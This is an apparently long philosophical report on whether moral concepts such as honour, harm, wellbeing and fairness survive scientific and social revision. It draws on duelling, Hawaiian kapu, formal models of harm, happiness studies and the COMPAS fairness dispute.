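In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had publicly accused him of plotting to bring Catholicism into the government. Wellington's shot missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air and then apologised.

Anthony Appiah points out in *The Honor Code* (2010) that the case against duelling was very old by the time the practice died out. The law treated killing in a duel as murder, Christian writers had condemned it for centuries, and anyone could see that being a good shot did not show who was telling the truth. Gentlemen knew all this and fought anyway, because a man who refused a challenge lost his honour.

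Appiah thinks duelling ended in Britain because honour stopped requiring it. Duelling had set gentlemen apart from everyone else. In 1614 Francis Bacon hoped gentlemen would give it up once barber-surgeons and butchers started doing it, and Appiah argues that something similar eventually happened. As the middle classes gained influence and some of them took up duelling, it began to look ridiculous. In 1844 the army changed its rules to say that it was fitting for honourable men to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology. The new rules also threatened duellists with dismissal, so shame was not the only pressure on them.

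The army told officers that they had been wrong about what honour required, not that honour was an illusion. Appiah defines honour as a right to respect, and people could keep that idea while giving up the belief that a gentleman must fight anyone who insults him. In this report's terms, this was revision. In 1800 many officers would have called the duty to fight essential to honour, which is another reason to be careful with claims that some belief about morality is non-negotiable.

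### Words that people can no longer use

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel", "chaste" and "blasphemous" do. "Good" and "right" are thin, because someone who hears only that an act was right learns almost nothing about what happened. People can refuse to use a thick concept at all. When a barrister asked Oscar Wilde in 1895 whether a story was blasphemous, he replied that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. If he had said no, he would have accepted that stories can be judged by whether they are blasphemous.

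In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Suppose the members of a society have never questioned the concept of chastity. They apply it carefully, correct one another, and withdraw accusations that turn out to rest on false gossip. Williams would say they know who is chaste. Then they start to ask why anyone should live by this standard, and find they can no longer use the word sincerely. Nobody can know that a neighbour is chaste without thinking in those terms, so they have lost some knowledge, even though they have not forgotten anything or found that a particular judgement was false.

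The main objection is that people can only know what is true. Suppose people once knew that a certain woman was unchaste, where "unchaste" implied that she had done something bad. Then she did do something bad, and reflection has stopped them from recognizing it. If she did nothing bad, they never knew that she was unchaste, and reflection has corrected their mistake. So it is hard to see how they could have both known this and been right to give up the concept.

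Williams compares an outsider to a visitor at a school where the pupils have their own slang for places. Although the visitor isn't entitled to use the slang, they can see that a pupil has said something true with it. But "unchaste" is difficult because using it blames someone, which using slang for a building doesn't do.

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn preferred to split thick concepts into a description and an evaluation. On this view, "unchaste" might describe certain sexual behaviour and add disapproval. If reflection removes the disapproval, people can still identify the behaviour. Williams and John McDowell doubted that this works in general, because an outsider who didn't understand the point of a thick concept could not tell how to apply it to new cases. Their objection is plausible for cruelty, since cruel acts have little in common apart from what makes them cruel, but less plausible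 for chastity, a concept an outsider could probably learn to apply quite well.

### Why science might not be able to replace them

Some philosophers think a deeper theory could never replace concepts like these. McAllister (2026), in *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences*, starts from how scientists keep track of what they are studying. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current moves a compass needle. Physicists explained this first by forces between currents and later by fields, but anyone with a wire and a compass could check that they were still explaining the same effect.

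Social phenomena are different, in McAllister's view, because we identify them through what they mean to people. Washing is a purification ritual only if the participants understand it as one, so a scientist who describes only water and moving arms is no longer describing the ritual. McAllister therefore expects any attempt to radically replace the old concepts either to miss the phenomenon or to bring those concepts back in. In 1913, for example, the behaviourist John Watson tried to rid psychology of mental states, but psychologists later returned to beliefs and intentions. Neuroscientists who study religious experience likewise have to ask people whether they were praying before they can say what happens in the brain during prayer.

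The example of kapu supports the first part of this argument. Francisco Marin, a Spaniard living in Hawaii, wrote in his journal for 7 November 1819, "This day all the women ate pork and they burnt all the churches". Without the concept of kapu, a reader could not tell why he mentioned the pork. But historians can use the concept to understand Hawaiians in 1819 without believing that any food is kapu today. Historians also need the concept of a witch to explain the Salem trials, although there were no witches. McAllister's argument shows that we need such concepts to understand the people who used them, but it gives us no reason to keep using them to forbid things or accuse people.

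Belief in witches also depended partly on things anyone could identify without interpretation, such as a dead cow, and a better theory could explain those same things. McAllister himself accepts that germs replaced bad air as medicine's explanation for disease because doctors could follow the same illnesses throughout. Much bodily harm may be similar, since a doctor can track a burn or an infection through any change of theory. It is harder to see what people could track in this way for unfairness.

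Wilfrid Sellars had a different reason for thinking that science could not replace talk of persons and duties. In 1962 he described two images of human beings, a manifest image that contains persons with reasons and obligations, and a scientific image that contains the unobservable things scientists postulate to explain what we observe. Sellars treated science as the final authority on what exists. But he thought that calling someone a person also includes them in a community whose members share intentions about what they shall all do in certain circumstances. Because intentions are not descriptions, a better description cannot replace them. Sellars concluded that we should join the language of persons to the scientific image instead of trying to reduce that language to scientific terms. Hilary Kornblith, whom Tümkaya quotes, takes the stricter view that we should accept features of the manifest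 image only if they are also part of the scientific one.

Sellars's distinction explains the difference between witches and kapu quite well. To call a woman a witch was mainly to describe what she could do, and the description was false. The eating kapu was partly a shared intention not to eat together, which Hawaiians could give up without discovering anything. It also came with beliefs that could be false. Kamakau reports, for instance, that people once thought a ruler who failed to proclaim the kapu would not rule for long. (Liholiho died of measles five years after his father, which proves little either way.)

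However, Sellars's view doesn't determine which intentions a community should share. A community could combine modern physics with the kapu as consistently as with fairness. If he is right, physicists cannot refute a concept of fairness, but people can still abandon it for other reasons.

### Discovery, interests and power

Hawaiians had some evidence against the kapu before 1819. A few had broken it in secret and come to no harm, foreigners broke it openly, and people in the Society Islands had abolished a similar system without ill effects. But the anthropologist Malcolm Webb doubts that the foreigners' example troubled Hawaiians much, because foreigners did not belong to the system of ancestry and ceremony that the kapu regulated.

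The people who ended the kapu also had a lot to gain. Kamehameha's favourite wife, Ka'ahumanu, had declared herself co-ruler, but as a woman she could not enter the temples, where men may have settled political questions. William Davenport points out that priests could undermine a ruler by interpreting omens against him. The priests also used up labour and food when the chiefs wanted more sandalwood to trade for foreign goods. Stephenie Levin adds that a new king traditionally redistributed the land, which threatened the holdings of Ka'ahumanu's family. The rulers also had guns by then, so they depended less on ritual to stay in power. Rhodes and Greene think all of these pressures probably played some part.

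The decline of duelling owed little to discovery. Its critics had hardly any new arguments by 1844, but duelling no longer raised a gentleman's standing. Chastity is a mixed case, because contraception changed the likely consequences of sex, while women who earned their own living had less need to satisfy a future husband's standards. The moral "ought" survived the loss of belief in a divine lawgiver, which Anscombe considered essential to it. Of these cases, the end of the witch trials owed most to evidence, though judges with authority over the accusers had to act on it.

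A better theory of human beings may therefore threaten the concepts of harm and fairness less than a change in who benefits from using them. But people can stop using a concept while the thing it describes still exists. If kapu was a legal status, Liholiho could end it by refusing to enforce it. However, if a government forbade its courts to mention harm to prisoners, that harm would be harder to complain about, but the prisoners would be just as injured.

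## Harm and wellbeing under closer description

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. He thought that every attempt to say what harm is had failed, and he blamed the concept itself. He wrote that harm deserves to "go the way of phlogiston", a claim that Johansson and Risberg quote and dispute in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*.

### Better off without it

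Bradley thought the best available definition was the counterfactual comparative account. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) describes it roughly as the view that an event harms you overall if you would have been better off without it. If a cyclist knocks you down and breaks your wrist, we compare your life with the one you would have had if she had missed you. A painless death can harm someone too, because a longer life might have been better for them. The account also works with any theory of what makes people better off.

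The counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms you only if you would have been better off without it, has trouble with preemption, in which one cause acts before another can. Suppose someone poisons your coffee and you spend a week in bed. If he had not done it, a second poisoner would have given you the same dose. You would have been no better off without the first man's act, so on this account it did not harm you. The second man did not harm you either, because he did nothing. In Johansson and Risberg's example, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed both. The account implies that he did not harm Batman and, if we define benefit in the same way, that he benefited him.

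Failures to benefit people cause the opposite problem. In one of Bradley's cases, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the account counts the decision as a harm to Robin. Johansson and Risberg describe a stranger case, in which Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better one, so the account implies that the present harmed Robin.

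A defender could accept that Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs, and add that not every harm is wrong. But many people think we have stronger duties not to harm others than to help them, and that distinction is hard to draw if every failure to help is a harm. In *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme revises the account to focus on certain relevant alternatives. That might deal with the counterexamples, but only if we can tell which alternatives are relevant without first deciding who harmed whom.

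*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* argues that even in most standard cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful act nor true that he would not have been. For example, if a burglar had not broken a man's leg, the man might have gone out that evening and been hit by a car. The argument seems too strict, since we can often say that someone would very probably have been better off, and that may be enough.

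Even a clear comparative harm may not be worth preventing. In an example from *Worthless harm prevention* (2019), a thief is going to steal a winning lottery ticket from your friend, who would otherwise have become rich. You could prevent this great harm by distracting your friend so that they never pick up the ticket, but they would be no better off. Preventing a burn is different because it spares the person pain.

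### Bad states and bad effects

The main rival is the causal account, on which an event harms you if it causes you to be in a bad state. The first poisoner caused your illness, so he harmed you, whatever the second man would have done. The difficulty is to say what makes a state bad. Johansson and Risberg test three answers:

| A state is bad if it is | A case this gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Bad in itself | Painless killing would normally be harmless, since being dead is not bad in itself |
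| Worse than the person's earlier state | A mother drugs her son, who is recovering from a long illness, so that he stays as ill as he was |
| Worse than the state the person would otherwise be in | The second-best golf clubs still count as a harm |

In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) tries to combine two of these ideas, that harm is being worse off than before and that harm is being badly off.

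Johansson and Risberg think philosophers have overlooked an obvious definition, which is that an event harms you if it adversely affects your wellbeing. They do not define "adversely affects", but they point out that we understand it well enough elsewhere. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if another event would otherwise have done as much damage.

Their definition gives the right answer about the poisoner, the Joker and the golf clubs, but mainly because it lets us use our judgement in each case. It is less helpful when people's judgements differ. It also makes clear that harm depends on wellbeing, so any change in the concept of wellbeing will probably change the concept of harm.

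### Should philosophers drop harm?

Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted philosophers to replace it with more coherent notions. Alastair Norcross's proposal is less drastic. He thinks the basic facts are comparisons, such as that an act left you worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. When we say that the act harmed you, our listeners can tell from the context which alternative we have in mind. If we say the Joker harmed Batman, we are probably comparing what he did with leaving Batman alone.

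Ben Eggleston objects in *Some Acts Really Harm* that, on Norcross's approach, someone could truthfully call an act harmful one day and truthfully deny it the next. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) that a radically different approach is bound to have implications that seem strange. We accept something similar about "tall", since a boy can be tall for his class but not for his basketball team.

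Other philosophers think Bradley's worries do not justify giving up the concept of harm. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) argues that neither the claim that the concept is defective nor the claim that harm has no moral significance makes a good case for scepticism. Anna Folland defends the principle, usually credited to John Stuart Mill, that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Critics say we should reject this principle because nobody can define harm. Folland answers that the principle can be plausible without a complete and problem-free definition.

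The comparison with phlogiston is misleading. Chemists could say what phlogiston was supposed to do, and they came to think that nothing did it. Bradley's argument relies on cases in which the definition of harm conflicts with our certainty that somebody was, or was not, harmed. That certainty is not proof, since villagers were certain about witches, but nobody disputes that the poisoned coffee put someone in bed for a week. Even "bachelor" has no exact definition, so the lack of one is weak evidence that harm is unreal. At most, Bradley has given philosophers a reason to do without the category of harm, as botanists do without the category of weeds.

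### Two formal models

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough to calculate it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. They count a loss as harm and a gain as benefit, and measure the two separately.

Their main example concerns two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who get it. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80 per cent but kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. If doctors gave each treatment to 1,000 patients, we would expect these results:

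| | Of 500 who would have lived anyway | Of 500 who would have died | Total alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 500 live | 300 live | 800 |
| Second treatment | 400 live | 400 live | 800 |

Both treatments raise the survival rate from 50 to 80 per cent. If we count a life as 1, the first has an expected benefit of 0.3 per patient and no expected harm, and the second has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a doctor who looked only at the average effect would have no preference, while one who gave extra weight to harm would choose the first.

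An ordinary trial could not distinguish the treatments, because 800 patients per thousand would survive in both groups. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. From the survival rates alone, either treatment could have killed anywhere from none to 200 of those who would have lived. To find out how many it killed, we also have to know how the treatment works.

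The definition preserves the idea that harm is a loss compared with an alternative. In this simple form it also inherits the problem of the two poisoners. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with that problem by adding causation and a default level of wellbeing, which we can think of as how well off a person could normally expect to be. Applied to the poisoned coffee, their definition works roughly like this:

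1. You are worse off than the default, which is good health.
2. The first poisoner caused this. To check, we hold fixed the fact that the second man did nothing, and suppose that the first man did nothing either. You would then have been well.
3. The first man's act did not save you from anything worse, since you would otherwise have been equally ill.
4. So he harmed you.

The default also resolves the golf club case. If Robin had no reason to expect any clubs, he is not below his default when Batman keeps them.

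The third condition is there because we don't usually count it as harm when someone prevents a worse outcome. But it seems to have the awkward consequence that if one attacker breaks your arm, and by doing so happens to stop another from breaking both, the first may not have harmed you.

These models weaken Bradley's case, since they show that people can reason precisely about harm. But somebody has to choose the default. If Batman had promised Robin the clubs, we might raise Robin's default and say that Batman harmed him by keeping them. The promise would have changed what Robin was entitled to expect, though not how much he would have enjoyed the clubs. We cannot learn from medicine or physics what people are entitled to expect.

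### Words for harm that have widened

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had been widening their concepts of harm for decades, a process he called concept creep. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction, prejudice and mental disorder. Some of these concepts now cover new kinds of event. Psychologists once studied bullying mainly among schoolchildren, for example, but later applied the word to offices and the internet. Other concepts, such as trauma, now cover milder events. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's manual described trauma as generally outside the range of usual human experience, but later editions dropped that restriction.

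Researchers have since tested this on large collections of text, with mixed results. Naomi Baes and colleagues reported in 2023 that the words psychologists used near "trauma" had become less severe over the decades. The same year, Yu Xiao and colleagues looked for a similar change in "anxiety" and "depression", using more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and more than 500 million words of general American text. They found instead that the neighbouring words had become more severe in both collections, perhaps because people increasingly discuss the two conditions in clinical terms.

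*Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right* reports evidence that concepts that matter more to conservatives have widened in a similar way, although critics often associate concept creep with the political left. A 2018 experiment by David Levari and colleagues suggests one possible cause. They showed people a long series of blue and purple dots. When the blue dots became rarer, people started to call some of the purple ones blue. Participants did much the same when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. So as serious harms become rarer, people may start to apply the same words to milder ones.

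A concept can come to cover more cases without changing. Astronomers did not change the concept of a planet when they discovered Neptune, and doctors who learn that childhood neglect has lasting effects have discovered a cause of harm. But if people know exactly what an insult does to someone and still disagree about whether to call it abuse, they disagree about the concept of abuse. The text studies cannot easily distinguish discoveries from changes in a concept, because both put old words into new contexts.

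### Three theories of wellbeing

If an event harms people by affecting their wellbeing, we need to know what wellbeing is. Derek Parfit sorted the theories into three families in 1984, which Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, describe roughly as follows:

- **Hedonism:** a life goes well for someone if it contains more pleasure than pain.
- **Desire theories:** a life goes well if the person gets what they want, or would want if they were well informed.
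- **Objective-list theories:** a life goes well if it contains certain good things, such as friendship or achievement, whatever the person feels about them or wants.

In a survey of professional philosophers, 53 per cent accepted an objective list theory of wellbeing, 19 per cent a desire theory and 13 per cent hedonism. In the same survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which would give them any experiences they liked.

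New knowledge of minds could threaten each family of wellbeing theories in a different way. Hedonists need pleasure and pain to be real and to be similar enough for us to add them up. The pleasure of a cold drink feels nothing like the pleasure of finishing a crossword. If neuroscientists found that such pleasures had no more in common than jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, hedonists would have to explain what they were adding.

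Desire theories assume that desires exist, so they would be seriously undermined if Churchland were right about folk psychology. A smaller discovery already poses a problem for them. In experiments that began in the late 1980s, Kent Berridge and colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food, but their faces still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems, so a drug user may crave a drug she no longer enjoys. Desire theorists can say that she would not want the drug if she were well informed, but then they need a reason to count the informed desire and ignore the actual craving.

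Objective-list theories of wellbeing depend on psychological concepts, even though they seem the safest from scientific revision because no brain scan could show that friendship is not good for people. Most lists include knowledge, which requires beliefs, and friendship requires people to care about one another. The lists are also hard to test, because two people may disagree about whether fame belongs on a list while agreeing about everything that fame does to people.

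### One word in many practices

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that it is a mistake to look for a single theory of wellbeing, because the word means different things in different practices. A stranger who helps you up after a fall and asks how you are doing wants to know whether you can walk, while an old friend who asks the same thing over dinner wants to know about your life. Alexandrova thinks scientists likewise need a different theory for each group they study. She and Ramesh Raghavan proposed that children do well when they develop the abilities they will need later and also engage with the world in ways that suit a child, but this account would fit a dying patient poorly.

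According to the Happier Lives Institute, the most common measure of subjective wellbeing is a question about how satisfied people are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers often call the answer "happiness", although the everyday word usually refers to feelings. *Does the good life feel good?* reviews nine models of flourishing and finds that they differ substantially on what makes a life good.

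The measures can also diverge, though less than researchers once thought. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but that their daily mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. When Kahneman and Killingsworth analysed the data together in 2023, mood levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth.

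A critic of Alexandrova could say that the stranger and the friend are asking about the same thing in different amounts of detail. Disagreements between practices give this some support. Suppose a school programme raises test scores but makes the children miserable. If a teacher says it is good for their wellbeing and a doctor says it is bad, they seem to contradict each other, which would be puzzling if they meant different things by "wellbeing".

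Some philosophers have wanted to drop wellbeing from ethics or give it a smaller role. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the idea of something being good *for me* is confused, because the phrase can mean only that the thing is good and that it is mine. T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that people rarely need the concept of wellbeing in making their own decisions. Someone visits a friend because she likes him, not because the visit will add to her wellbeing.

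Scanlon seems right about many decisions, and he allowed that the concept of wellbeing is more useful when we act on someone else's behalf, as parents do. Sacrifices are also hard to describe without it. If a woman gives up a career she loves to look after her father, she may think this is the best thing to do, but we also want to say that she is worse off in some way, and Moore's view leaves no obvious way to say that.

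### What people count as happy

Psychologists usually define happiness by people's feelings and satisfaction with their lives. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) asked whether ordinary people's idea of happiness also includes morality. In one study, participants read about a nurse, Sarah, who nearly always feels good and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives sick children vitamins, and in the other she poisons them. Other participants read about a janitor or an uncle. The 184 people who read both versions of a story, and accepted that the character felt good in each, rated the good character's happiness at 6.48 out of 7 and the bad character's at 5.63. Experts on happiness gave similar answers.

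To try to rule out other explanations, the researchers ran a further study with 203 people. The good characters again scored higher on "is happy" (6.59 to 5.87), but the two kinds of character scored almost the same on "feels good" (6.60 and 6.57). So participants did not seem to think the bad characters felt worse.

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, re-examined the first study and found that 67 per cent of the people who read both versions gave the two characters the same rating. The difference in the averages came from the other third. Many of them said the bad uncle, who rapes his niece, must be sick or secretly unhappy. By the original researchers' count, about 48 per cent of the explanations for different ratings mentioned the characters' states of mind, and about 22 per cent described morality as directly relevant.

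Kneer and Haybron therefore tried to describe wrongdoers whom readers would not assume to be disturbed. They asked 164 people to compare a contented slaveholder with a contented doctor in the American South of the early 1800s, or a cruel tribal warrior with a kind trader. About four in five gave both men the same happiness rating. When asked directly, about four in five also said that calling someone happy implies nothing about their morals. The "feels good" result is some evidence against the explanation that readers assume wrongdoers are disturbed, but a reader can accept that a man feels good and still suspect that something is wrong underneath. Most people probably do not treat morality as part of happiness, though a minority may.

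*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* used the same approach with 283 people and distinguished three ideas that philosophers often conflate. Immorality lowered ratings of how happy a person was by 0.36 standard deviations, how well they were doing by 0.43, and whether they led a good life by 1.02.

The studies in *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) included questions about a cheerful man who does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants judged his happiness and wellbeing mostly by how he felt, but the deception affected their answers about whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than their answers about whether he was "happy".

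Bronsteen and colleagues tested all three of Parfit's families. They gave each of 1,253 people one story about a man called Richard, and asked how well his life went for him, from 1 to 7. Each story varied one feature of his life:

| What varied | Low | High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy he was | 3.86 | 6.68 | 2.8 |
| How successful he was | 5.42 | 6.71 | 1.3 |
| Whether he had wanted that life | 5.59 | 6.55 | 1.0 |

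In a second study, with 1,128 people, a happy person who lacked the life she wanted scored 5.57, while an unhappy one who had it scored 3.71. All three features counted, but happiness counted most. The researchers admit that being sad throughout life may simply be a bigger change than lacking success. The participants were also mostly American. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* covers 7,551 definitions from 12 countries, and there too people most often described happiness as an inner state, feeling or attitude.

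### Suffering as a sample

Everyone has been hurt, so people can point to examples of suffering, as they can to samples of water, and use them to correct their beliefs about it. They have done this with pain. During the Second World War, Henry Beecher found that only about a quarter of the badly wounded soldiers he questioned wanted something for their pain. Doctors gave up the intuitive theory that pain is proportional to injury, but they kept the concept of pain.

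The concept of pain may still split into several. Some patients on morphine say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, which suggests that the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness. Jennifer Corns argued in *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020) that the mechanisms vary so much between pains that scientists should not expect useful generalisations about pain as such, though people can keep using the word in everyday life. The unpleasantness matters more to harm than the sensation does. If grief, nausea and burns turned out to be unpleasant for quite different reasons, there would be several kinds of suffering, and we would still have examples of each.

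Other parts of the concept of harm have no such samples, since nobody can point to the badness of a painless death or of a betrayal that the victim never discovers. Whether these are harms depends on a theory of wellbeing, and whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs depends on what we take as the default. A discovery about the brain could correct our beliefs about suffering without settling either question.

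### The five outcomes

| | Harm | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Likely for suffering and injury, but no single structure covers painless death too | Hedonism fits everyday judgements best, but people also count success and desires |
| Revision | Likely for the belief that an event is harmful or not regardless of any comparison | Likely for beliefs about what makes people's lives go well |
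| Fragmentation | Possible, since losses and bad states can come apart | Likely, since practices use different measures |
| Purpose-relative category | Likely for the default, but a victim's suffering does not depend on our purposes | Likely for the choice of measure, but not for whether someone is miserable |
| Elimination | Unlikely, since failed definitions do not make injuries unreal | Unlikely, since sacrifice is hard to describe without it |

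The evidence favours retaining the concept of harm for central cases and revising it for less central ones. The best evidence against revision is that we can judge the poisoned coffee case at once, without choosing a default. If researchers found that people in very different societies settle on the same defaults, and could explain why, we might retain more of the concept unchanged. If they found that people respond to losses and to bad states in systematically different ways, it would be better to say that the concept had split. Eliminating it would require something much more surprising, such as a convincing argument that no state is ever bad for the person in it.

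Mild fragmentation seems most likely for wellbeing. The main evidence against it is that people can answer a single question about how well Richard's life went, and feelings, success and desires all affect the answer. If life satisfaction and mood nearly always rose and fell together, and the same process explained both, one concept might be enough. If policies often raised one and lowered the other, and people had no stable way of trading them off, the fragmentation would be more serious.

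Any split in the concept of wellbeing would also affect the concept of harm. Suppose a drug leaves a pianist calm and content but ruins the fine control of her hands. Her doctor would have to tell her that the drug has helped her, judged by her mood, and harmed her, judged by what she wanted to do with her life.

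## Fairness and its incompatible definitions

Wellbeing may cover several things, such as mood and success, but a person can have plenty of each at once. Fairness poses a harder problem, because researchers who tried to define it exactly produced several reasonable definitions that can almost never all be met at the same time.

### A dispute over a risk score

American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its questionnaire does not ask about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants in Broward County, Florida, did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica called the tool biased. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with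 a high rating went on to reoffend at similar rates, so the rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

Both sides had their figures right, but they were using different measures:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.

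Northpointe wanted the share of people labelled high risk who go on to reoffend to be equal across groups, and ProPublica wanted the false positive and false negative rates to be equal. Calibration applies Northpointe's idea to every score. If a tool is calibrated within groups, 70 per cent of Black defendants with a score of 0.7 will reoffend, and so will 70 per cent of white defendants with that score.

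Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an equation connects the three measures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. A share p × (1 − FNR) of the group reoffend and get a high rating. For each of these correct ratings, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken high ratings. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

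Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high rating in group A as in group B, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups by the other two measures. We could raise group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent by giving high ratings to 160 of its 800 non-reoffenders, but then only half of its high ratings would be correct. Or we could lower group A's rate to 5 per cent, but if 80 per cent of the group's high ratings still had to be correct, the tool could identify only 100 of its 500 reoffenders.

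In Chouldechova's data the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. (These base rates may themselves be misleading, because researchers usually count arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.)

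Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with human judges would not remove the conflict.

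Educational testers had a similar argument in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify fairness, because whenever two groups' data differ, a tool that passes every test on the list will fail some other test. But this standard is very strict. If the data included shoe sizes, a difference in shoe size would count as a failure, and hardly anyone would call that unfair.

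### Has fairness split?

"Fair" may now have several meanings, as "acid" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. The principle favours Northpointe if defendants count as alike when they have the same score, and ProPublica if they count as alike when they go on to behave in the same way.

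If fairness has split, we should expect specialists to replace the word with narrower terms, while other people go on using it where the difference does not matter. Specialists already talk about "predictive parity" and "equalized odds". But ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about more than the meaning of a word, because a court that banned the word "fair" would still have to decide whether to use COMPAS, and they would give it different advice.

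### Are most of the criteria mistaken?

A second possibility is that most of these definitions were never about fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving each person a coin at random and sending each person at random to one of two rooms. Every coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. We predict heads if the label says more than 0.5, and tails if it says less. Nothing about this seems unfair to anyone, and no other method would predict better. Now suppose the coins happen to fall as follows, with each kind landing heads exactly as often as its label says:

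| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

All three measures differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups holds. He concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

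If Hedden is right, people would keep the concept of fairness but stop believing that it requires equal error rates, much as they kept the concept of a planet when they stopped believing that planets circle the earth.

Hedden's critics doubt that his example carries over to courts. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, point out that we can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin, whereas a defendant's score depends on what other people did. They think people have some right to be treated as individuals, so fairness may require more of predictions based on other people. This objection doesn't refute Hedden's conclusion, since he needed only one fair case in which the criteria fail, but it makes the conclusion much less useful to a court. Others object that the rooms have no history of injustice, unlike the racial groups whose members COMPAS scores.

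Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the defenders' claim that calibration ensures a score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group. Suppose 60 per cent of both Black and white defendants with a score of 0.6 reoffend, but the figure is 70 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. It is then unclear what 0.6 means for a Black woman.

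*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2024) compares COMPAS with hiring. If past sexism has left more men than women qualified for a job, a man with a favourable assessment can be more likely to be qualified than a woman with the same assessment. Many people would not think fairness requires the employer to correct for this. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why fairness would require courts to make a similar correction. Lippert-Rasmussen is more confident that the two cases should be treated consistently than he is about how to resolve the puzzle.

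If both Hedden and his critics are right, no statistical criterion is strictly necessary for fairness. The theorems would then limit what we can measure, but they wouldn't show that the concept of fairness is flawed.

### One concept with conflicting demands

The remaining possibility is that fairness is a single concept with several requirements that can conflict. Someone who would never have reoffended can complain if people in another group who also wouldn't have reoffended are much less likely to be jailed by mistake. Someone else can complain if a person who poses the same risk gets a lower score. Both complaints seem reasonable, and both are about fairness.

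On this view, people will keep the concept of fairness but have to give up the belief that a perfectly fair option always exists. They will also still disagree after agreeing on the statistics, because they weigh the complaints differently.

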